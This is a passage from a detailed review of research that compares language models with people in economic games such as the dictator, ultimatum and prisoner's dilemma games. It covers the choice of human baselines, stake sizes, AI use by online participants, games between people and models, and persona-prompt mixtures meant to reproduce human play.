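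Before collecting any data, the researchers would state how closely the model must match people. They might require the average gift to be within $5 of people's, the share who give nothing within 5 percentage points, and the rate of repeated answers within 10 points. The design is large enough to test the average. If people's gifts have a standard deviation of $25 and the model's average varies by $4 between wordings, the 90% margin of error on the difference is about $2.50, so a model whose average came within $2.50 of people's would pass. Testing the share who give nothing would need more than 400 people, because the margin of error on the human share alone could be about 4 points.

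GPT-4 gave about twice as much as the MobLab students, so comparing averages would be enough to show that it differs from them. A model that drew its gifts at random from the human distribution would match people on the average gift and on the share who give nothing. Its repeated answers would probably not match a person's, which would make it unsuitable for repeated games, but it could still be used to predict how a crowd of strangers divides money once.

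## Who the human baseline is

GPT-4 offered an even split every time it was the proposer in the ultimatum game. This is somewhat generous compared with the 40% that people offer on average across published experiments. It would be extremely generous compared with some groups of people and slightly stingy compared with others.

### The same game in fifteen societies

*In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) studied how much people's play varies between cultures. Nearly all earlier subjects had been university students, whose average ultimatum offers in industrial societies are close to 44%. Twelve field researchers therefore ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers in 12 countries. Proposers divided a sum worth a day or two's wages, and in most of the experiments the players did not know who their partners were. The table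 gives some of the results.

| Society | Average offer | Most common offers |
|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 15% and 25% |
| Hadza (small camp), Tanzania | 27% | 20% |
| Tsimané, Bolivia | 37% | 50%, 30% and 25% |
| Hadza (big camp), Tanzania | 40% | 50% |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 30% |
| Orma, Kenya | 44% | 50% |
| Aché, Paraguay | 51% | 50% and 40% |
| Lamelara, Indonesia | 58% | 50% |

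GPT-4's offer of 50% is nearly twice the Machiguenga average and below the Lamelara average. Even the two Hadza groups differed by 13 percentage points.

Responders varied at least as much. The Hadza refused 24% of all offers. The Machiguenga refused only one of 21, although more than three-quarters of their offers were below 30%. The Au and another society in Papua New Guinea, the Gnau, refused offers of more than half about as often as low ones. Henrich and colleagues attribute this to local gift-giving customs, in which accepting a large gift brings an obligation and a lower status.

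Two features of a society together explained 68% of the variation in average offers: how much people gain from working with others outside the family, and how much they buy and sell in markets. The Lamelara are an example of the first, since they hunt whales in canoes with crews of a dozen or more. An individual's age, sex and relative wealth did not significantly predict their offer.

Henrich and colleagues suggest that people asked themselves which familiar situation the game resembled and acted as they would in it. Orma players named the public goods game *harambee*, after their custom of collecting money for schools and roads, and contributed 58% of their money. The Machiguenga, who cooperate little outside the family, contributed 22%. People seem to retrieve a way of playing from what they know, which complicates Teo's contrast between people who work out their choices and models that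 retrieve them.

Play also changes with training and age. In the guessing game, audiences at game theory conferences guess lower than students. Children's giving rises and falls as they grow up, so some meta-analyses leave children out.

### Where published comparisons get their human figures

Teo lists 15 studies from 2022 to 2026 that he says directly compare models with people in strategic games. By his account, two of them have no human subjects, including Lorè and Heydari's study of framing. Nine rely on figures from earlier publications. Another two use existing data on individual choices. Mei and colleagues used the MobLab data, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used records from the original market experiment.

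Only two studies recruited their own human participants, both largely to see how people and models play together. Akata and colleagues had people play with GPT-4, and *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* tested how people change their guesses when they face a model. Studies therefore usually compare a new experiment on a model with an old experiment on people.

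Teo compiled much of the table from abstracts, and some entries don't match the papers. He lists GPT-4 among the models for Aher and colleagues' ultimatum game, but that study used only older models. He also writes that the sizes of the differences in Mei and colleagues' individual games can't be extracted, but the paper reports them.

Two other entries make the human baseline look better than it is. Guo (2023), in *GPT in Game Theory Experiments*, had copies of GPT-4 play five rounds of the ultimatum game with each other. The prompt told each copy to pretend to be a human who maximises payoffs, thinks strategically and is either selfish or concerned with fairness. Fair proposers offered about 40% on average and selfish ones about 30%. Guo notes that the fair proposers' offers match the average in Oosterbeek and colleagues' meta-analysis. But experimenters don't normally tell their subjects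 to care about fairness, and the selfish proposers' offers were about ten percentage points below that average.

In *Simulating Strategic Reasoning*, Sreedhar and Chilton (2024) also simulated five rounds between greedy and fair players. Two separate GPT-4 agents behaved consistently with people in 88% of 40 simulations, compared with 50% when one model played both sides. Sreedhar and Chilton read earlier experiments and decided which choices to count as human, so the 88% measures agreement with their expectations. For example, they required a greedy responder to refuse an even split, although a person who simply wanted money would accept it. Teo calls the baseline a "persona-pair human reference", which wrongly suggests that the data came from greedy and fair people.

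Teo concludes that a meta-analysis of these studies isn't yet possible, because they measure different outcomes and take their human figures from very different experiments. The best-documented difference in his table comes from Brookins and DeBacker, who found a gap of 28 percentage points between how often GPT-3.5 and people cooperated. The gap would be 20 points if the baseline were the MobLab students, and 18 if it were the average of 37 prisoner's dilemma studies. People cooperated up to 97% of the time in individual studies, so a researcher could also find a baseline that makes the model look uncooperative.

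Converting results to a common scale with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by a standard deviation, doesn't solve the problem here. Suppose a model always gives $50 and people give $26 on average, with a standard deviation of $25. Dividing the $24 gap by the human standard deviation gives a d of 0.96. The usual formula pools the variation of both groups. Because the model's variation is zero, the divisor falls to $17.70 with samples of equal size, and d rises to 1.36. A more uniform group of people would also produce a larger d from the same gap in dollars.

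### Real and imaginary money

Experimenters usually pay people according to their results, while a model only reads about the money, even when the instructions are identical. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) gave models the same instructions that people had received in an earlier experiment. The people had earned $2.50 for taking part, and their points became tickets in a $30 lottery. The models read about the lottery too, but its outcome didn't affect them.

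Whether this makes the comparison unfair depends partly on how strongly money affects people's choices. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) pooled 31 studies with 3,233 participants who played for real money. Larger sums had almost no effect on the share people offered in the ultimatum game (d = 0.02). In the dictator game, people gave a slightly smaller share of larger sums (d = 0.14). If gifts out of $100 have a standard deviation of $25, an effect of that size is a difference of $3.50. The dictator game effect was larger in studies that compared very different sums.

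Responders seem to be more sensitive to the stakes. *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* reports on the Indian village experiment that Polachek and colleagues copied. Villagers became less likely to refuse a given percentage as the sum grew, and refusals approached zero. Refusing a low offer punishes the proposer, but the responder gives up far more money when the offer is 10% of several months' wages than when it is 10% of a few dollars. A model that accepts every low offer could therefore behave much like villagers playing for large sums and unlike students playing for $10.

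Results from other games are mixed. Larney and colleagues cite one experiment in which stakes did not affect cooperation in a public goods game, and another in which people sent less in a trust game as the stakes rose. In dictator games, people give less when they have earned the money than when the experimenter hands it to them.

None of this shows how people play when the money is imaginary, because they may still take a decision more seriously for a small real payment than for a large hypothetical one. Studies comparing real with hypothetical money have had varied results, which is why Larney and colleagues excluded hypothetical games. Researchers could address the problem by adding a group of people who know they will not be paid. This group would face the same incentives as the model, and comparing it with a paid group would show how much payment matters in that game.

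### Confusion, learning and rewritten instructions

Some people misunderstand the rules, and in several classic games their mistakes look like kindness. In the dictator game, the selfish choice is to give nothing, so a confused player can only depart from it by giving more. Suppose that 90% of dictators understand the game and give $25 on average, while the other 10% pick a number at random between $0 and $100. The average gift rises to $27.50, although nobody has become more generous. The same applies to contributions in the public goods game. Any such confusion among human players would make a generous model look more human.

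Researchers often test comprehension and exclude people who fail. Henrich and colleagues removed anyone who did not seem to understand the game. This makes the choices easier to interpret, but the baseline represents only people who understood. Exclusions for various reasons can remove many participants. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) started with 366 people and analysed 236. Of those 236, 18.6% said they had at some point doubted whether their group was made up as described, though excluding them did not change the main findings.

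Models make mistakes about the rules too. Guo found that some copies of GPT-4 cooperated in the final round of a prisoner's dilemma partly on the mistaken premise that defecting could provoke the other player to defect in the same round. This is impossible because the players choose simultaneously. If a study screened only people for comprehension, it would exclude confused human players from the comparison but keep the model's confused sessions.

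In a long game, people also learn and get tired. Contributions to a public good usually fall over the rounds, perhaps because people learn that they earn more by keeping their money, or because others gave less than they had hoped. Researchers should therefore compare a model's choice in a fresh session with people's first choices. Fatigue matters more in games like the 300-round rock-paper-scissors ones, where a person whose attention wandered would look like a weak strategist.

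Researchers sometimes rewrite a game's instructions for a model, as Guo did, but rewording can also change people's choices. *Taking games* (Flage, 2025) pooled 39 experiments in which dictators took money from the other player instead of giving it. They left the other player 35.5% of the money on average, compared with 27.5% in the ordinary dictator game. If the model reads one version and the people read the other, the wording alone could produce an eight-percentage-point gap.

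### Participants who use AI

Researchers now recruit many of their subjects through online platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), where participants can open a chatbot in another window. An AI agent, a program that operates a web browser by itself, could even complete a whole study. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that passed 99.8% of standard quality checks. If AI-generated answers enter the human data, researchers are partly comparing models with models.

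The best evidence on how often people in online studies get help from a chatbot comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used it at least weekly, and matched them with the workers' 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT for a study, they had used it for only 1% of submissions. The share did not detectably grow over time, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the cases. The true rate may be higher because most of these workers also used other AI services, or it may be lower because the sample excluded people who rarely use ChatGPT.

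Other estimates are higher. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms in the summer of 2025 and looked for signs of AI use, such as copying a question and pasting in an answer. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk of using AI. The Prolific figure is only four people out of 50, and the survey asked for written answers, which tempt people to use a chatbot more than choosing between two buttons does.

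Estimates of how many participants are AI agents conflict. Andrew Gordon, a researcher at Prolific, and his colleagues recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms for *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. They detected agents in 11% to 16% of responses on MTurk and at most 1% elsewhere, though the detected responses looked more like the work of scripted bots than of AI agents. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded the study and has not let outside researchers examine its detector. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that 6% to 41% of participants failed its AI tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some who failed online may have been careless people, who are probably rarer when an experimenter is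 in the room.

Suppose that people in a dictator game give $26 on average without AI, and that everyone who uses AI gives $50, as GPT-4 did. If 1% use it, the average gift rises by 24 cents. At 16% it rises by nearly $4, and at 41% by about $10. This error would make models look more like people than they are, but at the rate that Sehgal and colleagues found, it is too small to matter.

Asking a chatbot for advice also may not change a person's decision. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people decided how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another person, and some decided without any discussion. Neither kind of advice changed how much they chose to give. A participant who copies the chatbot's number to finish quickly could still distort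 the results.

Detecting AI use is harder in games than in surveys. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues found in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) that written answers distinguished agents from people best, but most canonical games require only a number or a choice. About half of the AI-assisted submissions in Sehgal's data involved such answers, which Prolific's detector for AI-assisted answers doesn't check. *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (2026) reports disabling copying and pasting and requiring a comprehension test, but acknowledges that these measures would hardly stop someone from asking a chatbot on a second device.

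Older human data are free of AI-generated answers but may be in the models' training text. If new participants are well screened, a few AI-generated answers currently look like the smaller risk.

### What a fair baseline requires

The people and the model should play the same game, with the same wording, number of rounds and information about earlier play. Both should have to pass the same comprehension test. Researchers should say which population the people represent, and preferably recruit them for the comparison. Teo adds that incentives should match and that the same people should play at least three games, so that differences between games can't come from differences between groups of people.

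No published comparison meets all of these conditions. Manning and Horton come closest in how they recruited people. They preregistered the design, the models' answers and the analysis before collecting any human data, so they couldn't pick a flattering baseline afterwards. Each person took a comprehension check before choosing. After exclusions, 4,249 people remained across 1,490 games, or just under three per game. That is enough to measure how well a model predicts people on average, but far too few to compare the whole distribution of choices in any one game. All the participants came from Prolific, so the results don't extend to people like the Machiguenga.

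Wang and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors study comes closer to matching the conditions of play for people and models, with matched payoffs and similar instructions. However, it used existing human data, and only the models had a written record of earlier rounds.

Gao and colleagues compared models in the 11–20 game with two different human groups, an approach other researchers could copy more easily. If a model differs from each human group by more than the groups differ from one another, the choice of baseline is unlikely to explain the difference.

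## What changes when people and models play each other

Most of the human choices in these comparisons come from people playing other people. For example, Mei and colleagues' estimate that GPT-4 would earn $205 in the first round of the prisoner's dilemma assumes that its partners would cooperate 45% of the time, as often as MobLab players did with their classmates. At GPT-4's own rate of cooperation, it would earn an average of about $25 plus $400 times its partner's probability of cooperating. If people cooperated with GPT-4 only 30% of the time, it would earn $145, and at 60%, it would earn $265.

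In a repeated game, the players also react to each other. Suppose a person defects at random in 5% of rounds. A tit-for-tat partner responds to each defection with one of its own, and over ten rounds both players cooperate in about 91% of rounds. A grim trigger partner cooperates until the first defection and then defects in every later round, so both cooperate in only about 76% of rounds. The two partners would behave identically against someone who never defects.

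### GPT-4 against models and programs

Akata and colleagues started with games between models. GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 70B and two older OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, played many two-player games with two options. Each model played ten rounds with every other model and with a copy of itself. The published total of 1,224 games fits nine pairings of three models better than 25 pairings of five, so it may date from an earlier version of the study. GPT-4 won 99% of the points available to it in games where one outcome is best for both players, 87% in the prisoner's dilemma family and 80% in games where the players need to match but prefer different options.

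The researchers then had GPT-4 play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the rest, so it scored 90 points and the program scored 10. If GPT-4 had kept cooperating, it would have scored 72 and the program 82.

Akata and colleagues call GPT-4 both selfish and unforgiving, but only "unforgiving" fits all their results. GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds with a program that always cooperated, earning 80 points when constant defection would have earned 100. It also cooperated throughout with a copy of itself, even in the last round, where backward induction implies defection. Both results are consistent with grim trigger, the strategy of cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting in every remaining round.

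GPT-4 remained unforgiving when the researchers added a cover story, stated an explicit goal or made the game longer, but information about the opponent changed its play. It started cooperating again after a defection when told that other players sometimes make mistakes, a hint that also makes people more forgiving. When told that the opponent would defect once and then always cooperate, GPT-4 defected in every round.

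The other game was the Battle of the Sexes, named after a couple who want to go out together but disagree about whether to see football or ballet. If both choose the same option, the player who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. Taking turns earns each player 85 points over ten rounds.

Against a program that alternated between the two options, GPT-4 chose its preferred option every time. Their choices matched in only half the rounds, so GPT-4 scored 50 points and the program 35. GPT-4 had gained points in the prisoner's dilemma by not forgiving defections, but here it missed out on 35 points by not alternating. When the researchers gradually changed the payoffs until GPT-4 preferred the other option, it chose that one every time.

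GPT-4 could nevertheless recognise the pattern. When asked to predict the program's next move, it was right from the fifth round onwards, or from the third when it was only watching two other players. When it had to make a prediction before each choice, it began taking turns in the fifth round. It then matched the program in eight rounds out of ten, which is worth 71 points. Normally GPT-4 had to answer with a single token, so it couldn't write down a prediction before choosing.

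### Why two studies describe GPT-4 so differently

GPT-4 looks much more forgiving in Mei and colleagues' study than in Akata and colleagues'. In Mei and colleagues' study, it cooperated in 25 of 30 third rounds after its partner had defected twice. In Akata and colleagues' study, it faced the same two defections from a program that always defected, and it never cooperated again. GPT-4 usually cooperated in the first round and defected in the second in both studies, so the results diverge in the third. The table shows how the two experiments differed.

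| | Mei and colleagues | Akata and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the options | "Push" and "pull" | Letters such as J and F |
| Form of the reply | Text containing a decision | One token |
| Temperature | 1 | 0 |
| Rounds | 5 | 10 |
| Payoff to each if both cooperate | $400 | 8 points |
| Payoff to each if both defect | $300 | 5 points |
| Lone defector and lone cooperator | $700 and $0 | 10 points and 0 |

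The payoffs and the length of the game probably don't explain the contrast, because both gave GPT-4 more reason to forgive in Akata's version. In that version, a player who cooperates with a partner who defects again loses 5 points, and restoring cooperation gains 3 points per round, so two rounds of restored cooperation more than make up for the loss. In the MobLab game, the loss is $300 and the gain is $100 per round, so breaking even takes three rounds. Akata's GPT-4 also had seven rounds left after the third round, compared with two in the MobLab game.

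Temperature could explain why GPT-4 never forgave, but probably not why it usually defected. If GPT-4 had a 40% chance of cooperating again at a temperature of 1, it would never do so at 0. But a model that forgives in 25 of 30 sessions at a temperature of 1 should normally forgive at 0 too.

The names of the options may have mattered, since "push" and "pull" have everyday meanings that single letters lack. Akata and colleagues tested other letters, but that doesn't rule out an effect of the words' meanings. Mei and colleagues also told GPT-4 that it was a helpful assistant, and the two teams may have used different versions of the model.

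The form of the reply seems the most likely cause, because GPT-4 chose differently in Akata's experiments when it could write something first. But writing first doesn't always make a model more cooperative, as Li and Shirado found with GPT-4o. To find the cause, researchers would have to run one of these dilemmas several times, changing a single feature each time.

### People against GPT-4

Akata and colleagues next recruited 195 people through Prolific to play ten rounds of each game. They told participants that each opponent could be a person or an artificial agent, but everyone played GPT-4. In one group GPT-4 answered directly, and in the other it predicted the person's move before choosing its own. Participants earned £3 plus a bonus of up to £2 that depended on their points.

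The table shows the estimated effect of having GPT-4 predict first. The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the data are if the groups differ than if they don't.

| Outcome | Estimated effect | 95% interval | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes: person's score | 0.74 | 0.32 to 1.15 | 80.6 |
| Battle of the Sexes: both chose the same option | 0.33 | 0.15 to 0.51 | 13.4 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: person's score | 0.10 | −0.31 to 0.51 | 0.2 |
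| Prisoner's dilemma: both cooperated | 0.24 | 0.05 to 0.42 | 6.5 |
| Person thought the opponent was human | 0.54 | Misprinted | 17.6 |

The paper gives the last outcome the same interval as joint cooperation, 0.05 to 0.42, which can't be right because the estimate, 0.54, falls outside it.

As in the tests against a program, people coordinated better with GPT-4 in the Battle of the Sexes when it predicted their move before choosing its own. When it did this in the prisoner's dilemma, people and GPT-4 cooperated with each other slightly more often, but people's scores hardly changed. People were also more likely to think that the predicting version was human. They guessed after each game, so they may have taken successful coordination as a sign of a human partner.

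The experiment didn't pair people with each other, so it can't show whether GPT-4 was a better or worse partner than a person would have been. It also doesn't show how people play when they know they face a model, since both groups received the same instructions about their opponents.

### Guessing against ChatGPT and Claude

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes told people whom they were playing. In April 2024, 72 students played a three-player guessing game with a target of two-thirds of the average and a £3 prize. Each student played once against two other students and once against ChatGPT and Claude.

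The students guessed 29 on average against people and 23 against the models. Half of them guessed lower against the models, by an average of 18.2, while 38% guessed higher, by an average of 7.3. Three students chose zero, the equilibrium, against people, and eleven did against the models. Six of those eleven said they expected the models to reason their way to zero. Four expected the models to cooperate by choosing zero so that everyone would share the prize, although it would also have been split equally if everyone had chosen any other number together.

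These students were wrong about the models. The researchers had already collected guesses from GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, and both had chosen 50. Any guess below 50 beats two guesses of 50, so the students who chose zero still won. But against two models that choose zero, as GPT-5.4 apparently does, only a guess of zero would earn a share of the prize. A person playing against a model therefore needs to know how that particular model plays.

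The evidence that people guess lower against models is not very strong. Every student played against people first, so some may have guessed lower against the models because they understood the game better by then. One of the four sessions began with the three-player game against people. Without that session, the average difference falls from 6 points to 4.1 and is no longer significant (p = 0.15). Barak and Costa-Gomes also report that the best reasoners were especially likely to choose zero against the models, but their figures for the size of this group vary from 12 to 17.

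### Repeated games with GPT-5.2

A larger experiment used a much newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which is a reasoning model from December 2025. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people in two British laboratories play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas each. Participants knew whether their partner was a person or a chatbot. After every round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing, so players never knew which round would be last. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the cooperator earned nothing.

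| Partner | Chat | Participants | Cooperation by participants | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 54 | 49% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before each game | 72 | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before each round | 54 | 85% | 83% |
| Person | Before each round | 54 | About 77% | 69% |

Without chat, GPT-5.2 and the person playing it both cooperated in fewer than half of all rounds, mainly because of the people. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of nearly every game, so it would have looked extremely cooperative in a test of its opening moves. Only 50% to 65% of people cooperated in the first round, depending on the game, and when cooperation broke down, the person had defected first 99.6% of the time.

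People learned from experience. Without chat, the share of rounds in which both players cooperated rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three. GPT-5.2 began each game with no memory of earlier games, so the increase must have come from the people, who may have learned that the model returned cooperation. An experiment that records only one decision per person could not detect this learning.

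GPT-5.2 also seems more forgiving than GPT-4 was in Akata's study. Anwar and Georgalos estimated how well six simple strategies described each player's moves. Without chat, tit-for-tat accounted for about 90% of GPT-5.2's play and grim trigger for about 8%. They still compare GPT-5.2 to the unforgiving GPT-4, because GPT-5.2 punished defections for 2.4 rounds on average, while people did so for only 0.5 to 1.5. But a tit-for-tat player keeps defecting for as long as its partner does, so GPT-5.2's punishments may have lasted longer only because many people kept defecting.

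Earlier experiments often found that people cooperate less with machines than with each other. Anwar and Georgalos cite one by Karpus and colleagues in which people expected an AI to cooperate as much as a person would, but cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. Anwar and Georgalos did not find this when players could chat. People cooperated about 8 percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with each other, though the difference was borderline significant overall and not significant in the last three games. People may still cooperate less with models when they can't chat, which the study couldn't test because it had no pairs of people playing without chat.

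The comparisons are also weaker because the sessions with chat and GPT-5.2 took place in Lancaster, and those for the other two conditions in Birmingham. The change of laboratory is unlikely to explain the 35-point effect of chat, but it could explain part of the 8-point gap between partners. People also had 120 seconds to chat with the model before each round, compared with 40 seconds with another person.

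People may use different strategies with a model than with a person, even when they cooperate about as much. With chat before every round, the most common strategy was tit-for-tat against a person (40%) and unconditional cooperation against GPT-5.2 (40%). But these strategies look the same until somebody defects, and only 16% of the rounds with the model came after a defection, so it's uncertain how the people classed as unconditional cooperators would have responded if GPT-5.2 had defected.

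### When other players may use AI

People may also change their play when their partners are human but might consult a chatbot. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI*, studied this with two games for groups of four. In the public goods game, each player had 20 tokens, and every token contributed paid 0.4 coins to each member. In the weakest-link game, each player had 20 hours and could keep them for one coin each or spend them on a joint project. Every member received 1.6 coins for each hour spent by the member who contributed the least. In both games, each player earns 32 coins if everyone contributes everything. But in the weakest-link game, a player who expects the others to contribute everything does best by doing the same.

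The main comparison involved 161 people who were not allowed to use AI. Half learned that nobody in their group was allowed to use it, and half learned that some of the others might. Atella-Suri and Kube expected the possibility of AI use to reduce contributions, because people would expect the AI's advice to be selfish. They expected it to increase effort in the weakest-link game, because good advice would include the fact that everyone gains from high effort.

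| | Nobody may use AI | Others may use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods: tokens contributed | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| Public goods: contribution that others were thought to find appropriate | 8.6 | 6.6 |
| Weakest link: hours spent | 12.6 | 10.4 |
| Weakest link: hours expected from others | 11.4 | 9.4 |
| Closeness to group members, from 1 to 11 | 6.2 | 5.0 |

Contributions fell by 22% and effort by 18%. The paper reports 29% and 21% because it divides each difference by the lower average. The evidence is also weaker than the published p-values of 0.042 and 0.031 suggest. The paper used one-sided tests for its main predictions unless it stated otherwise. A two-sided t-test on the published averages gives p-values of about 0.07 for contributions and 0.05 for effort.

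People were still willing to match what others did. Atella-Suri and Kube asked players how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. When nobody could use AI, 73% chose to give more as the others gave more, and when the others could use it, 80% did. The players seem to have given less because they expected less from one another and felt less close to one another.

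People had little basis for predicting what a chatbot would advise. Atella-Suri and Kube asked each of two chatbots for advice 100 times per game. In the public goods game, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing 95 times, while Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing nothing 43 times and everything 54 times. In the weakest-link game, ChatGPT recommended no effort 81 times, and Gemini recommended maximum effort 95 times. A group whose members consulted different chatbots could coordinate badly even if everyone followed the advice.

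*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger experiment, with 3,552 people, in which a model could make a player's decision. People became less fair, trusting, trustworthy and cooperative, and coordinated less well. According to Atella-Suri and Kube's summary, this happened when people knew that a model had decided for their partner, but not when they were unsure. In the Bonn study, the mere possibility of AI advice seemed to be enough. The two studies involve different uses of AI, and the Bonn result is statistically fragile, so they don't establish how people react to uncertainty about whether AI was used.

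*Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) concludes that in mixed groups, cooperation depends on how the members behave rather than on whether they are human or AI. This is plausible for repeated games, where people can observe their partners and adjust. In a one-shot game, people may know only whether their partner is labeled human or AI.

### Testing predictions against live play

Researchers could test whether separate experiments on people and models predict how the two will play together by making a numerical prediction before running the live games. In games between people, they would measure how often a person cooperates after each combination of the two players' previous moves. They would measure the same for the model against a range of programs, including some that defect. They would then use these rates to simulate games between a person and the model and predict how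 often the two will cooperate in each round.

The live experiment would pair people with other people and with the model. Some participants would know which kind of partner they had, while the rest would know only that it could be either. If the prediction held only for the uninformed participants, then knowing that they were playing the model would have changed how the others played. If it failed for both groups, how people play with each other would be a poor guide to how they react to the model's moves. Including human pairs would also make it true that a partner could be a person, which it wasn't in Akata's experiment.

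Researchers have already used parts of this design. *When Trust Collides* (2025) had 30 people play language-model agents that were variously described as a human, a rule-based AI and a language model, which helps isolate the effect of the label. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) paired people with one another or with GPT-5 for 50 rounds, without telling them which, and also paired GPT-5 with itself. Human pairs and model pairs learned to form conventions, but mixed pairs did not. Testing only the first two would have suggested that mixed pairs would succeed too.

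Samples would have to be larger than in most of these studies. If cooperation rates vary between people with a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting an 8-point difference between two conditions 80% of the time takes about 150 people in each. Anwar and Georgalos had 54 in each of the two conditions that differed by 8 points. A study that paired people with each other would need even more, because once two people have played each other, their results are no longer independent.

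## Whether models can be made to reproduce human play

In most of these comparisons, researchers told the model the rules and let it answer as an ordinary chatbot. Some of them argue that a poor match with human play shows only that they asked in the wrong way. Mei, Xie and colleagues point out in their slides *AI Behavioral Science* that a default model gives a narrower range of answers than people do, but is "just one subject". They propose varying the prompt to widen the range.

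Models can plausibly be made to reproduce human play, because the text they learn from describes greedy people as well as generous ones. The claim is also hard to refute, since anyone can blame a failure on the prompt. Only games that researchers did not use to develop a method can properly test it. Even in those games, the method may match a group's overall behavior without matching any individual's, or do no better than a simple statistical rule.

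### Giving the model a character

Models follow broad instructions about character. In *The machine psychology of cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2025) had three versions of GPT-3.5 play a dictator game and a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The persona prompts described altruistic, cooperative, competitive or selfish players, such as a selfless philanthropist or a ruthless equities trader, and a fifth prompt was a control. The altruistic and cooperative players gave and cooperated the most, followed by the control, then the selfish and competitive players.

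The more specific predictions did less well. Phelps and Russell found convincing support for three of their ten hypotheses. One was that altruistic and cooperative players would cooperate more than selfish and competitive ones, and another was that they would respond to their opponent's behaviour in the repeated game. The 32,400 observations show that a persona prompt can shift GPT-3.5's choices in the expected direction. A researcher who wants to use the model as a stand-in for people also needs to know how far each prompt shifts its choices and how many people of each kind there are.

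In *Using Large Language Models to Categorize Strategic Situations and Decipher Motivations* (2025), Xie, Mei and colleagues looked for prompts that would produce the full range of human choices in classic games. The slides give three examples for the dictator game. A prompt about a naturally generous person produces gifts of 70%, one about fairness and balance produces 50%, and one about an assertive person who puts their own benefit first produces 30%.

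Xie and colleagues then used the wording of the prompts to study people's motives. They reduced each prompt to keywords, such as "fairness" or "benefit", and estimated how each keyword changed the amount given. This can show which words affect how much a model gives. But even if a prompt about fairness makes a model give $50, people who give $50 may do so out of habit or to look good.

### How a mixture is fitted

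No single prompt will reproduce a varied population, so researchers combine several. They run the model many times under each prompt and record how often it makes each choice. They then look for the proportions in which to mix the prompts:

choose weights w₁, w₂, … to minimise d(P, w₁Q₁ + w₂Q₂ + …)

Here P is the human distribution, Q₁ is the model's distribution under the first prompt, and d measures the distance between distributions. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1.

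Suppose 40% of people playing the dictator give nothing, 15% give $25 and 45% give $50. Suppose also that under a selfish prompt, a model gives nothing in 80% of sessions and $25 in the other 20%, and that under a fair prompt, it gives $50 in 90% of sessions and $25 in the other 10%. If half the sessions use each prompt, the model gives nothing 40% of the time, $25 15% of the time and $50 45% of the time, as people do.

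A perfect fit like this can be useless for prediction. A researcher could match any distribution by writing one prompt for each possible amount and weighting it by the share of people who chose that amount. Manning and Horton give the example of a prompt that tells the model to offer between $6 and $9, which may match people dividing $20 but makes no sense when they have only $5. Fitting the weights on half of the human data and testing them on the other half would not expose the problem, because both halves come from the $20 game. The researcher has to test the prompts in a different game, with their weights unchanged.

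### A reply to the failure in the 11–20 game

Manning and Horton applied this test to the 11–20 game. Gao and colleagues had described participants' age, income and education to models playing that game, but the models' choices still didn't match people's. Manning and Horton argue that such details give a model no guidance on how to reason about the other player, which is what the game measures.

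They wrote ten prompts for GPT-4o, most of them describing a person whose reasoning varies over a range of levels. They then weighted the prompts to fit the 108 students' choices in the basic game. A prompt for levels 1 to 3 received 47% of the weight, and one for levels 0 to 5 received 34%. Most of the rest went to a prompt for picking low numbers at random, and the prompt "You are Homo Economicus" received none.

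For comparison, they fitted three sets of prompts unrelated to strategic reasoning: 20 historical figures, the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types, and ten prompts each telling the model to always pick a particular number. They then used all the mixtures, unchanged, in the costless and cycle versions. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the students' choices. Like the Jensen–Shannon divergence, it is zero for identical distributions, but it has no upper limit and rises steeply when a model almost never makes a choice that people often make.

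| Prompts | Basic game, used for fitting | Costless version | Cycle version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Levels of reasoning | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Historical figures (89% Julius Caesar) | 2.16 | Worse than no prompt | Worse than no prompt |
| Myers-Briggs types (all one type) | 2.36 | Worse than no prompt | Worse than no prompt |
| Always pick a given number | 0 | Worse than no prompt | Worse than no prompt |

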